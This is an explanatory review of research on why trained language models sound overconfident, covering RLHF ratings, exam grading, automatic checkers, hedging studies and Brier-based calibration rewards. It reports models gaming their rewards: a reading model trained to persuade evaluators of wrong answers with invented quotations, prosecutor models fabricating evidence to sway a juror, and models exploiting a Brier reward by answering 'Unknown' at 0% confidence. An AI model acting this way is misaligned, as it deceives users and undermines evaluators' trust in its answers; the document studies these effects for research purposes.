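It might not, because the code cut each passage to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one was enough to settle the question. GPT-4o judged it insufficient in 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. GPT-4o can be wrong, but it could do the task, answering 95% and 92% of the questions correctly with the full passages.

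The reward models had even less information, because during reinforcement learning both received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the passage. The task-specific reward model was also trained without the passages, so it could learn which arguments tended to accompany right answers but couldn't check a quotation or an event against the story.

With the general reward, the reading model's accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after, which is about what guessing between two options would give. RLHF was therefore almost certain not to improve accuracy in this setting. The model could raise its reward only by arguing better for its guesses, and the reward model could not penalise invented quotations.

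The problem was milder in programming. The code allowed 384 tokens for the problem description and 384 for the program, and it cut off roughly 30% to 35% of the descriptions. Chandna and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that the output limit might have pushed the model towards dense code that would fit, which would be an innocent explanation for some of the loss of readability. In a longer version of the critique, which they posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

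### Training with the whole story

To find out what a better-informed model would learn, Chandna and colleagues made three changes to the reading task with the general reward:

- Both the model and the reward model received the whole passage.
- Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 2 7B, which can't take in such long texts.
- The model reasoned before it answered, where the original had answered first and argued afterwards. The reward model also got new instructions, which told it not to trust unverified quotations.

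Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. With the passage available, the model could earn more reward by getting the answer right.

The size of the gain is hard to interpret. A training curve for the same setup shows accuracy rising from 36%, which is worse than guessing, to 70%. Early in training, many responses ran out of space before reaching an answer, and these presumably counted as wrong. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning to finish in the required format. Llama 3.1 may already have been able to answer many of the questions once it could read the passages.

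Chandna and colleagues also ran a version with the new model and instructions but the old restrictions on the passage. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage mattered. But accuracy did not fall, and they conclude that "reward hacking", which they define as a rising reward with falling accuracy, was already absent. By that definition, the restrictions can't be the whole cause of the original pattern, although they attribute it entirely to the restrictions in their summary. The change of model or instructions must also have contributed, but they lacked the computing time to find out which. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days.

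The definition also leaves out how often people accept wrong answers, which matters most to a person judging them. In the original study, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, while acceptance of wrong answers rose by 23.5. A model whose accuracy stays at 50% could mislead people just as badly as one whose accuracy falls to 48%.

Nobody has shown the corrected model's answers to human evaluators. If 72% of its answers are right, the other 28% could still be more convincing than before. Suppose the false-positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original study with this reward. Evaluators would have accepted about 24 wrong answers per 100 answers before training and 20 after. They would miss fewer errors in total, but the remaining errors would be harder to catch.

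The corrected run provides little evidence about tone either, because the model was instructed to keep a "scholarly yet assertive tone". Any assertiveness in its answers could come from that instruction.

### A flaw or part of the design?

Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version of the critique. They describe their study as a "model organism", a small example of a problem, built deliberately so that researchers can examine it. On this view, the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They still consider the model's behaviour unintended because they did not prompt it to deceive people, fine-tune it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They add that intention is a matter of degree and that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

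They also defend the restrictions as realistic. People with limited time can't check every answer against a long article, and they withheld the passage from the reward model to simulate this. Popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and although the largest laboratories may be able to afford longer ones, many other companies can't.

The comparison with human judges is partly fair. The judges in the earlier debate experiments, which supplied the ratings for the task-specific reward, had not seen the whole story either. But as Chandna and colleagues point out, those judges had other help, such as a tool that marked which quotations appeared in the text. The reward models had no such tool, so the model being trained lost no reward for inventing a quotation.

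The claim to have built a model organism fits poorly with the original paper, which contrasts itself with studies that use rewards "designed to be hacked" and says it examines "standard, innocuous practices". Chandna and colleagues say that the paper never mentions the restrictions, which is nearly right. A table in its appendix omits the passage from the reward model's inputs. But the table also omits it from the inputs of the model being trained, which was given part of it, so readers could not have learned from the table how little text was available.

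The critique mainly changes the explanation of the reading result. Human evaluators did accept many more wrong answers after training, and nothing in the code changes that. But the study can't show that ordinary RLHF would have the same effect when the model and the reward model can both read the source. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback. They question how strong the effect is in standard training on paid raters' judgements. They reran one of the three settings, so the programming result in particular could still have either explanation.

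### When persuasion pays

In the earlier example of raters who miss errors, a confident tone raised approval without improving accuracy. More generally, if $a$ is the share of answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers that a judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, then

$$\text{approval}=a\,t+(1-a)\,f$$

Raising accuracy by one percentage point raises approval by $t-f$ points, while raising the acceptance of wrong answers by one point raises approval by $1-a$ points. If a judge always tells right answers from wrong ones, $t=1$ and $f=0$, so each point of accuracy adds a full point of approval. If the judge can't tell them apart, $t=f$, and greater accuracy doesn't raise approval at all.

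In the original reading task, the reward model resembled that second judge, and the model in training couldn't have improved $a$ much anyway, so persuasion was almost the only thing it could learn. The corrected run gave both models the passage, and accuracy rose.

The programming result suggests that a poorly informed judge may be enough. The model received the full description of about two thirds of the problems, so it could often have worked towards a correct program. But the reward depended only on the two easiest tests, so failing all the others did not lower it.

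More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The prosecutor had a full list of the evidence and three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger model. Its reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

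When a sceptical juror began at a probability of 10%, the smaller prosecutor raised it by 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. The prosecutor made about one invented claim per trial before training and more than six after. By the end of training, almost every trial with the sceptical juror contained false information, compared with 73% of trials with a juror who began at 50%. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, so the model did not need to invent evidence to persuade, but the reward didn't distinguish honest arguments from dishonest ones.

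The experiment is a weak guide to how often RLHF with human raters leads to fabrication, because a prosecutor's job is to persuade, whereas an assistant's is to answer, and because the juror was a model that also served as the auditor of false claims. It does show that access to the facts does not prevent fabrication when the reward depends only on being believed. As training went on, the models also became worse at recognising the same invented claims as false, including when the researchers asked them directly, outside the courtroom role. Wei and colleagues also found that teaching the models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them argue more honestly.

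## What else could make trained models sound sure?

A model could learn to sound sure even if its raters had no preference about tone. Developers also train it to imitate example answers, test it on exams that give no credit for "I don't know", and reward it when a program confirms that a result is right. If one of these causes most of the confident tone, correcting the ratings would change little.

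### Imitating confident examples

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to make each example answer more probable. The person who wrote the answer usually knew it or looked it up, so they had no reason to hedge, but the model may not know it. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on 1,000 factual questions with correct, plainly worded answers, and the model already knows 700 of them. On the other 300, it learns to state an answer plainly without knowing it. If no example shows how to respond when the model doesn't know the answer, it may answer every unfamiliar question in the same tone.

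Examples can also teach hedging. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) estimates how confident a model is in each claim it makes, adds a hedge of matching strength, and fine-tunes the model on the hedged text. The method uses no ratings, and it aims to teach the model when to hedge without changing how likely it is to give each underlying answer. If this can make a model sound less sure, fine-tuning on text without hedges can presumably have the opposite effect.

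Imitation is hard to separate from rater bias when the example answers come from another chatbot. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites a 2023 analysis in which Zhu and colleagues named instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes of poor calibration. If the synthetic examples come from an assistant that learned its tone from ratings, a new model could pick up that tone even if no one rated its own answers.

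Hedges still outnumbered strengtheners in the one model that Zhou and colleagues tested after fine-tuning alone. This counts against imitation as the main cause. Developers could check a new model by counting the hedges in its ordinary answers after fine-tuning but before any preference tuning. If the hedges are already missing, the model's own raters can't have removed them.

### Exams that reward guessing

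Most exams for language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this scoring is a major reason models still state falsehoods confidently after training.

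OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article for general readers, gives the example of a question about a stranger's birthday. A model that guessed a random date for each of 365 such questions would get about one right and 364 wrong, and it would still outrank a model that always answered "I don't know".

The incentive changes if wrong answers cost points. Kalai and colleagues consider an exam that subtracts $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake, where $t$ is a confidence threshold that the instructions state openly. The expected score for answering is then

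$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t=0.9$, a mistake costs nine points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose three points on average by answering, whereas on an ordinary exam it would gain 0.6. The same model, with the same knowledge, should therefore answer on one exam and abstain on the other.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

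The mathematics shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but it doesn't establish how strongly exams shape real models. Much of that influence is indirect, since developers tend to keep the methods and versions that score best. The paper doesn't compare models trained under the two kinds of grading.

The argument also explains guessing better than it explains tone. If the grader checks only the date, "I think it's September 10" and "It's September 10" get the same score. Right-or-wrong grading therefore discourages "I don't know" but doesn't necessarily discourage "I think", whereas raters who dislike doubt would discourage both. Grading could explain an assistant that has stopped abstaining but still hedges its guesses. If the assistant states its guesses plainly, something else has probably removed the hedges.

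### Rewards from automatic checkers

A program that checks answers in mathematics or coding doesn't score hedges, but training on its results can still make hedges rarer if hedged attempts fail more often. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of problems. Of the 50 that sound confident, 30 are correct, and of the 50 that contain hedges, 20 are correct. Training reinforces the 50 correct attempts, 30 of which sound confident, so the confident share moves from 50% towards 60%.

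The equations in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) imply that a training step that raises accuracy also raises a model's average numerical confidence whenever its more confident responses are more often right. The model becomes more overconfident only if its confidence grows faster than its accuracy.

Rewarding only correctness made a model more overconfident in one experiment. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with this reward and tested it on a 2024 mathematics competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured by a version of the expected calibration error that counts only groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362, although the model also became more accurate. Most of the overconfidence therefore predated this training and could have come from Qwen3-8B's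 earlier training.

Rewarding only correctness doesn't force a model to put all its probability on a single response, although Ma and colleagues also try to prove that it does. If several responses are right, any mixture of them earns the full reward. The reward does push the model to stop giving wrong responses, so when a question has only one right answer, giving it 100% probability earns more than giving it 60%. That certainty is justified on the training problems, but the model will be overconfident if it is equally certain on new problems, where it is right less often.

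*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also says that calibration doesn't emerge from a correctness reward and has to be trained for. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives more direct evidence by varying how the rewards for right and wrong answers depended on the model's stated confidence. Models tended to become overconfident or underconfident, depending on which the reward scheme favoured. A reward can therefore shift stated confidence in either direction without any human opinion about tone.

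The effect of automatic checkers should be strongest in mathematics and code, where they work best, at least at first, whereas rater bias should be strongest on subjects where raters can't easily spot mistakes. However, these studies measure confidence as a number, and none of them counts how often a model writes "I think" in an ordinary answer.

### Higher confidence in the assistant's own answers

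Chat software labels each message as coming from the user or from the assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this label affects a model's confidence. They showed six open-weight models a multiple-choice question and a proposed answer, which they placed either in the user's message or in the assistant's. Then they measured each model's confidence in the answer in three ways.

| How the researchers measured confidence | Extra confidence when the assistant gave the answer: average of six models | Extra confidence: GPT-5.2 |
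|---|---|---|
| Probability of the word "true" when asked if the answer is correct | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| A percentage the model states | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high", converted to a number | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

The researchers call this an "ownership bias". A sycophantic model should instead be more confident in the user's answer. The six models showed the same tendency on school mathematics, common misconceptions and questions without answer options.

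In the main test, though, the models had not chosen the answers themselves. The researchers put each of the four options, including the wrong ones, in the assistant's message in turn. Only one option can be right, so the four confidence levels should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, they added up to between 198% and 315% when the assistant gave the answers, and between 135% and 243% when the user did. The models were therefore responding to the label on the message, not to having worked out the answer earlier. The wording may also have contributed, since the requests for a percentage referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

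Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. Fine-tuning could teach this, because the assistant's messages in the examples are usually right. Ratings could teach it too, if raters prefer assistants that stand by what they said. The researchers tested finished models, so their results can't separate the two explanations. Repeating the test after each stage of training would show when the bias appears.

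The bias could explain why an assistant reports high confidence when a user asks how sure it is, but not why the original answer contained no hedge, because the model had no earlier answer to stand by when it wrote that one.

### Confidence before and after tuning

The researchers also measured how much of the models' miscalibration comes from the chat format and how much from instruction tuning, which turns a base model into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning and usually preference tuning. The average calibration error of the models' internal probabilities was 6.2% for the base models and 19.3% for the tuned models without the chat format. Adding the format raised the tuned models' error to 22.0%. Most of the increase therefore came from the tuning, although it also made the models more accurate.

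Studies from 2022 and 2023 had already reported that RLHF disturbs well-calibrated probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reprint two charts, published by OpenAI in 2023, which show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterwards. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala noted that training after the base stage reduces false statements but worsens calibration.

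RLHF can make a model overconfident even if raters always judge correctly which answers are right. A base model learns to predict text, and its training penalises probabilities that don't match how often things occur. If answer A is right in 60% of similar cases and B in the other 40%, the best prediction for A is 60%. But if the model is rewarded for right answers, giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time makes it right in 52% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while always giving A makes it right in 60%. Apart from the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the reward therefore favours raising the probability of A to 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. Worse calibration after RLHF is thus weak evidence that raters like confidence.

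Newer results show that stated confidence can follow a different pattern. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. For each question, the study identified the answer option to which the model gave the highest probability, then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. The table gives percentages, with the base model first and the tuned model second.

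| Model and test | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, school science | 80.6 → 81.6 | 49.6 → 60.4 | 35.3 → 22.8 | 6.9 → 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, academic subjects | 71.8 → 71.7 | 59.8 → 68.7 | 40.8 → 29.8 | 4.4 → 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, everyday knowledge | 85.2 → 82.5 | 27.4 → 39.0 | 59.1 → 47.0 | 1.6 → 12.7 |
| Mistral-7B, school science | 80.1 → 83.4 | 76.6 → 93.8 | 10.8 → 11.9 | 8.4 → 10.2 |
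| Mistral-7B, academic subjects | 59.6 → 59.7 | 84.9 → 91.5 | 36.6 → 35.4 | 1.2 → 22.3 |
| Mistral-7B, everyday knowledge | 57.4 → 69.2 | 47.9 → 92.2 | 24.9 → 27.6 | 5.1 → 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school science | 82.2 → 82.2 | 49.2 → 90.4 | 33.0 → 8.5 | 8.0 → 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, academic subjects | 64.1 → 68.4 | 48.2 → 91.8 | 16.6 → 23.7 | 0.5 → 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, everyday knowledge | 70.8 → 75.9 | 46.8 → 91.1 | 24.0 → 15.9 | 7.7 → 11.5 |

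In all nine comparisons, stated confidence rose and the calibration of internal probabilities worsened. The calibration of stated confidence improved in six and worsened in three.

The improvements came because most of the base models had been underconfident. On school science, the base version of Llama was right 82.2% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged 49.2%. The tuned version was no more accurate, but its stated confidence averaged 90.4%, much closer to its accuracy. On academic subjects, a similar rise took Llama from underconfident to overconfident. Qwen stayed underconfident after tuning. On everyday knowledge, it answered 82.5% of the questions correctly, but its stated confidence was 39%.

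A model can become more confident after training without becoming overconfident. The base models' low confidence scores may also be unreliable, since a model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may not respond sensibly when asked for a percentage. Because instruction tuning combines several kinds of training, the comparison can't show whether example answers, ratings or something else raised the scores.

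### Why wording and probabilities can move separately

A hedge is part of the text a model generates, so it has a probability of its own. For a hedged answer about Mauritania,

$$P(\text{"I think it's Nouakchott"})=P(\text{"I think it's"})\times P(\text{"Nouakchott"}\mid\text{"I think it's"})$$

where the last term is the probability of the city once the model has written the opening. Suppose a model starts 60% of its replies with "I think it's" and the rest with "It's", and names the right city 70% of the time after either opening. Training could cut the 60% to 5% and leave the 70% unchanged. The model would sound much surer, but its choice of city would be as uncertain as before. Training could also raise the 70% to 95% without affecting the hedges.

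Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning affected internal and expressed confidence differently in 23 model versions from five families, tested in seven languages. Tuning generally made internal confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones but worse calibrated. It improved the calibration of confidence the models expressed in words or percentages. The researchers attribute this improvement to the tuned models' greater ability to follow instructions and give answers in the requested format.

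A model may describe a probability in the wrong words even when it has the right number. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions about events such as floods and cancer. The models had to describe each prediction with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They usually chose the same phrase when the researchers repeated a prompt, but they sometimes used a weaker phrase for a higher probability. They did worse when they had to describe how uncertain the prediction itself was.

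The researchers then replaced the raw data with the exact figures, so the models no longer had to estimate anything. The problem remained, which shows that poor wording can occur without any error in the underlying probability and suggests that the problem lies in turning numbers into words. The result doesn't show how often a large assistant would mislead a user, because at least six of the nine models were small and the score also dropped if a model left some of the phrases unused.

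### An AI judge that favours hedges

If preference data shape tone, a model trained on the preferences of a judge who likes hedges should hedge more. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) gives an example from models that answer questions about images.

The researchers examined a public dataset in which GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, rated the answers. They kept pairs whose word counts differed by no more than 15%, so length could not explain much of the difference. The chosen answers contained 2,664 hedges and the rejected ones 1,794, a ratio of 1.48. At least one hedge appeared in 60.6% of chosen answers and 55.5% of rejected ones, so most of the gap came from answers with several hedges.

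They then used DPO to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, on pairs labelled by this kind of judge. Its answers to three sets of test questions contained 2.3 times as many hedges as before. The share of answers with at least one hedge rose from 79% to 98% on one set, from 77% to 100% on another and from 11% to 55% on the third. Longer answers could account for some of the increase, since these counts don't adjust for length.

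To test whether wording alone affects AI judges' scores, the researchers added hedges to 96 answers, for example changing "there is" to "there appears to be". Three newer judges, Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, all gave the rewritten answers slightly higher scores. But the rewriting also added a formal opening and a sentence of filler. A ten-word answer about an empty bench grew to 34 words, so the padding may have raised the scores rather than the hedges.

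When the researchers chose the winner of each pair by how well its content matched the image, chosen and rejected answers contained almost equal numbers of hedges (a ratio of 1.02), so the preference for hedges was not built into the answers themselves. Training a model on these labels and counting its hedges would be a good control that would show how much of the increase came from the judge's preference and how much from DPO itself.

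These results support the link from preference data to tone, but here the tone became less certain. The raters in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, by contrast, marked down answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected. The direction of the effect therefore depends on who judges, and probably also on what they judge. A small image model often describes things that aren't there, so "there appears to be a dog" may deserve a higher score than "there is a dog". On other tasks, AI judges can prefer the same kinds of answers as people, as GPT-4 Turbo did in the MultiPref data.

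### How models express doubt in 2026

The newest measurements suggest that models seldom hedge unprompted and rarely use emphatic language. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Nvidia, without asking for any statement of confidence. Of the wrong answers, 24.7% contained a hedge, 73.2% were plain or mildly qualified, and only 2.1% used emphatic words such as "definitely".

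Hedging was a weak sign of error. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, and the models hedged 11.1% of their right answers. A user who checked only the hedged answers would miss three quarters of the errors. Given one right and one wrong answer, the study's three-level tone score would rank the wrong one as less assertive only 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

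Sadi and colleagues also asked each question with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, up from 39.1% for the complete questions. Yet they hedged 27.3% of these wrong answers, against 22.3% of wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The models mentioned the missing detail or stated their assumption in only 5.7% of their answers to incomplete questions.

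This partly fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues, since the models usually guessed. But the models asked for clarification about a third of the time, which earns no points on a right-or-wrong exam. The grading argument also doesn't explain why so many guesses came without a hedge, because adding "I think" wouldn't have lowered the score.

Gemma 4 31B hedged 39% of its wrong answers, while Nemotron 3 Super hedged only 17.5%. The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have lowered the hedging rates for all of them. The coding of tone is also less certain than it looks, because the two raters, who also wrote the study, agreed only moderately at first and perfectly only after they reread the definitions and scored the answers again. The five models did not include the most widely used assistants.

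Asking models to hedge doesn't necessarily make their hedges informative. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) told 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to hedge when uncertain. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by generating more answers to the same question and measuring how many did not contradict it. They then averaged this figure for each hedge.

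The averages were close together, so a model's "possibly" and its "probably" often stood for similar levels of confidence. The averages also shifted between tasks. For GPT-5, the typical error in predicting internal confidence from a hedge was 0.11 within one kind of task and 0.26 across kinds. Much of the consistency between tasks came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the ranking of phrases had an average correlation of 0.88 between tasks when unhedged sentences counted as one of the phrases, but only 0.27 without them.

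Some models express too much doubt. Terranova and colleagues found cases where a model's words or percentages implied less than 25% confidence in the answer it had chosen from four options, even though random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

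## Can ratings or rewards be changed so that tone follows accuracy?

An assistant will learn to hedge on the answers that are likely to be wrong only if something in training connects tone with accuracy. Developers can try to make that connection by changing what raters see and judge, or by changing how the reward depends on confidence.

### Changing the ratings

Specialist raters would help if they caught errors that crowdworkers miss. In Wu and Aji's study and in MultiPref, length and style swayed experts somewhat less than other raters, but neither result concerns confident wording. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study still missed many errors. Specialists are also expensive, and a general-purpose assistant would need them in every subject.

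Developers could instead give raters the correct answer before they compare responses, so that a confident tone can't hide an error. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an audit that did this. The raters, who had at least a bachelor's degree in a scientific or technical field, saw the prompt, a reference answer and two anonymous responses. They judged correctness first and considered length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break a tie. The audit doesn't show how a model trained on such ratings would sound. The best experimental support comes from Sah and colleagues, who found that advisers' confidence made little difference once participants learned the true answers for free.

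The protocol needs a reference answer, which doesn't exist for much of the advice and opinion that people ask chatbots for. It could also discard comparisons that would train a model to hedge. When both responses are wrong, raters may label the pair "both bad", so a wrong answer that expresses doubt is not rated above one that sounds certain.

Asking raters to score errors and style separately is cheaper, but it doesn't seem to be enough. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reported fewer errors in assertive answers even when marking errors was their only task, and Wu and Aji's crowdworkers favoured long answers even when judging accuracy alone. Separate scores stop raters from knowingly putting style ahead of accuracy, but they can't account for errors that no rater noticed.

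Another proposal is to show raters only pairs of answers that sound equally sure, so that tone can't decide which one wins. This requires a good measure of assertiveness. Ghafouri and colleagues built one from 800 texts, including newspaper comments, Reddit arguments and scientific writing, and its average squared error was less than half that of earlier measures. However, individual coders' scores typically correlated at only about 0.7 with the average score, so two answers that sound equally sure to most people may not sound that way to a particular rater.

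Rewriting can also produce matched answers, and *DynaCF* (2026) uses it to test reward models. It neutralises features such as tone, length or formatting in the chosen answer of a pair, keeps the content, and measures how the reward model's preference over the rejected answer changes. If the rewritten answer loses to the rejected one, the original won because of its style.

Showing raters only pairs of answers that match in tone would remove the bias toward assertive answers. But raters would then never compare a hedged answer with a confident one, so the model couldn't learn from their ratings when to hedge, and it might keep whatever tone it learned earlier.

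A rubric could have raters judge whether an answer's confidence fits its correctness. It could use the order that Fein and colleagues used to test reward models, which ranks an unhedged correct answer highest, an unhedged wrong answer lowest, and hedged answers in between. For human raters this is only a proposal, and it would work only if they knew which answers were right. The order also treats all hedges alike, so "I'm fairly sure" and "this is a wild guess" would get the same score.

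Developers can also check the raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't reflect a real preference, because people answer even when they have no opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. But this method would not remove a rater who consistently prefers the confident answer. It would be more useful to show the same rater the same content in different wordings, which the researchers recommend for detecting preferences that depend on framing.

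*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, which suggests that careful reading makes ratings more reliable. But raters can also agree because they share a bias, so agreement alone doesn't show that their ratings are accurate.

### Why honest confidence can earn the most

A stated probability can express degrees of doubt that a simple rubric ignores. A proper scoring rule is a formula that rewards accurate probabilities by giving a model its best expected score when its stated confidence equals its actual chance of being right. The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better.

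Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and states a confidence of $q$. Its expected Brier score is

$$0.6\,(1-q)^2+0.4\,q^2=(q-0.6)^2+0.24$$

The squared term on the right is never negative and is zero only when $q$ is 0.6, so the model gets its lowest average penalty, 0.24, by stating 60%. The average penalty is 0.25 for stating 50%, 0.33 for 90% and 0.40 for 100%. The model can't get below 0.24 unless it can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

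Squaring the gap is essential. If the penalty were the gap itself, a model that was right 60% of the time would have an average penalty of $0.6(1-q)+0.4q=0.6-0.2q$. This is lowest when $q$ is 1, so the model would do best by claiming certainty. PPO-C has a similar problem, because its reward is also linear in stated confidence.

The Brier score has a loophole when it is the only reward. A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence receives no penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a correct answer:

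$$R=a-(q-a)^2$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer with probability $p$ of being right gets an average reward of $p^2$ if the model states its confidence honestly. At 60%, that is 0.36, compared with 0.20 if the model claims certainty and zero if it deliberately gives a wrong answer. The average reward is therefore highest when the model gives its best answer and states its true chance of being right.

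If the Brier penalty counts twice as much as the correctness reward, the expected reward for honest confidence becomes $2p^2-p$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. On those questions, the model would do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* found that this can happen in practice. When the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero. They also tested the doubled penalty on questions with some of the source material removed. On the hardest group, the model got 9.6% right, compared with 21.0% when they rewarded only correctness and 20.3% when the two parts had equal weight. With the doubled penalty, accuracy collapsed on one set of mathematics problems but barely changed on another.

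Models that exploited these rewards sometimes replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence. They gave this honest-looking reply even to some hard questions that they could have answered correctly.

The same correctness-plus-Brier reward also follows from the exams that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which the penalty for a mistake depends on a confidence threshold. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first told a model the threshold, which varied from question to question. The model largely ignored it and refused too often, even when mistakes carried no penalty. They then had the model state its confidence and treated it as answering only when that confidence was at or above the threshold. Averaging a rescaled exam score over all thresholds gave this reward.

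### Calibration and accuracy after training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset where each answer depends on two relevant paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. In a separate experiment, they trained it on 15,000 mathematics problems.

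The table compares the base model with models trained on correctness alone and models trained on the combined reward. Each cell gives the accuracy followed by the expected calibration error of the stated confidence, both in percent.

| Training | Same kind of question | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, compared with HotpotQA training | 39.7 / 53 | 53.3 / 40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0 / 37 | 53.9 / 46 |
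| HotpotQA, correctness plus Brier | 62.1 / 3 | 56.2 / 21 |
| Base model, compared with mathematics training | 56.1 / 39 | 47.8 / 45 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9 / 26 | 52.5 / 49 |
| Mathematics, correctness plus Brier | 72.7 / 10 | 50.9 / 25 |
| Mathematics, correctness plus Brier after examples | 72.2 / 8 | 43.8 / 18 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration on the kind of question used in training and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also helped on other tests, though the error there was still large, at 21% or 25%. In the last row, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This gave the best calibration but reduced accuracy on unfamiliar tests by about seven points compared with the combined reward alone.

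Calibration on HotpotQA improved partly because the model got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, not only because it stated lower confidence overall. Given one right and one wrong answer, the model trained on correctness alone did no better than chance at giving the right one higher confidence (0.50). The model trained with the combined reward scored 0.69. PPO-M hardly improved this measure.

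The model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, which raised the average response length from 113 to 249 tokens. Without the analysis, the calibration error on HotpotQA was 9% instead of 3%. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to write a similar analysis reduced its error only from 37% to 34%, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

Wu and colleagues report similar results for Qwen3-4B, also trained on mathematics. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the combined reward gave 75.5% accuracy and a 3.2% calibration error, compared with 70.5% and 22.3% for training on correctness alone. On the 2025 competition, the figures were 62.1% and 7.7% with the combined reward and 60.8% and 30.1% with correctness alone. Their calibration error is smoothed, so it does not depend on where researchers draw the boundaries between groups.

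Wu and colleagues also tested the model on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, without training it on such questions. They describe its calibration there as comparable to that of much larger models. Its calibration error fell from 82.1% to 45.9%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45.1% but far above GPT-5's 9.8%. The trained model was right only 5.8% of the time, so an error of 45.9% means it was still extremely overconfident. Its score for telling its right answers from its wrong ones rose from 0.56 to 0.70.

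Other methods apply the Brier score at different points in training. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a version of it to fine-tune a model's stated confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses reinforcement learning and also accounts for the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

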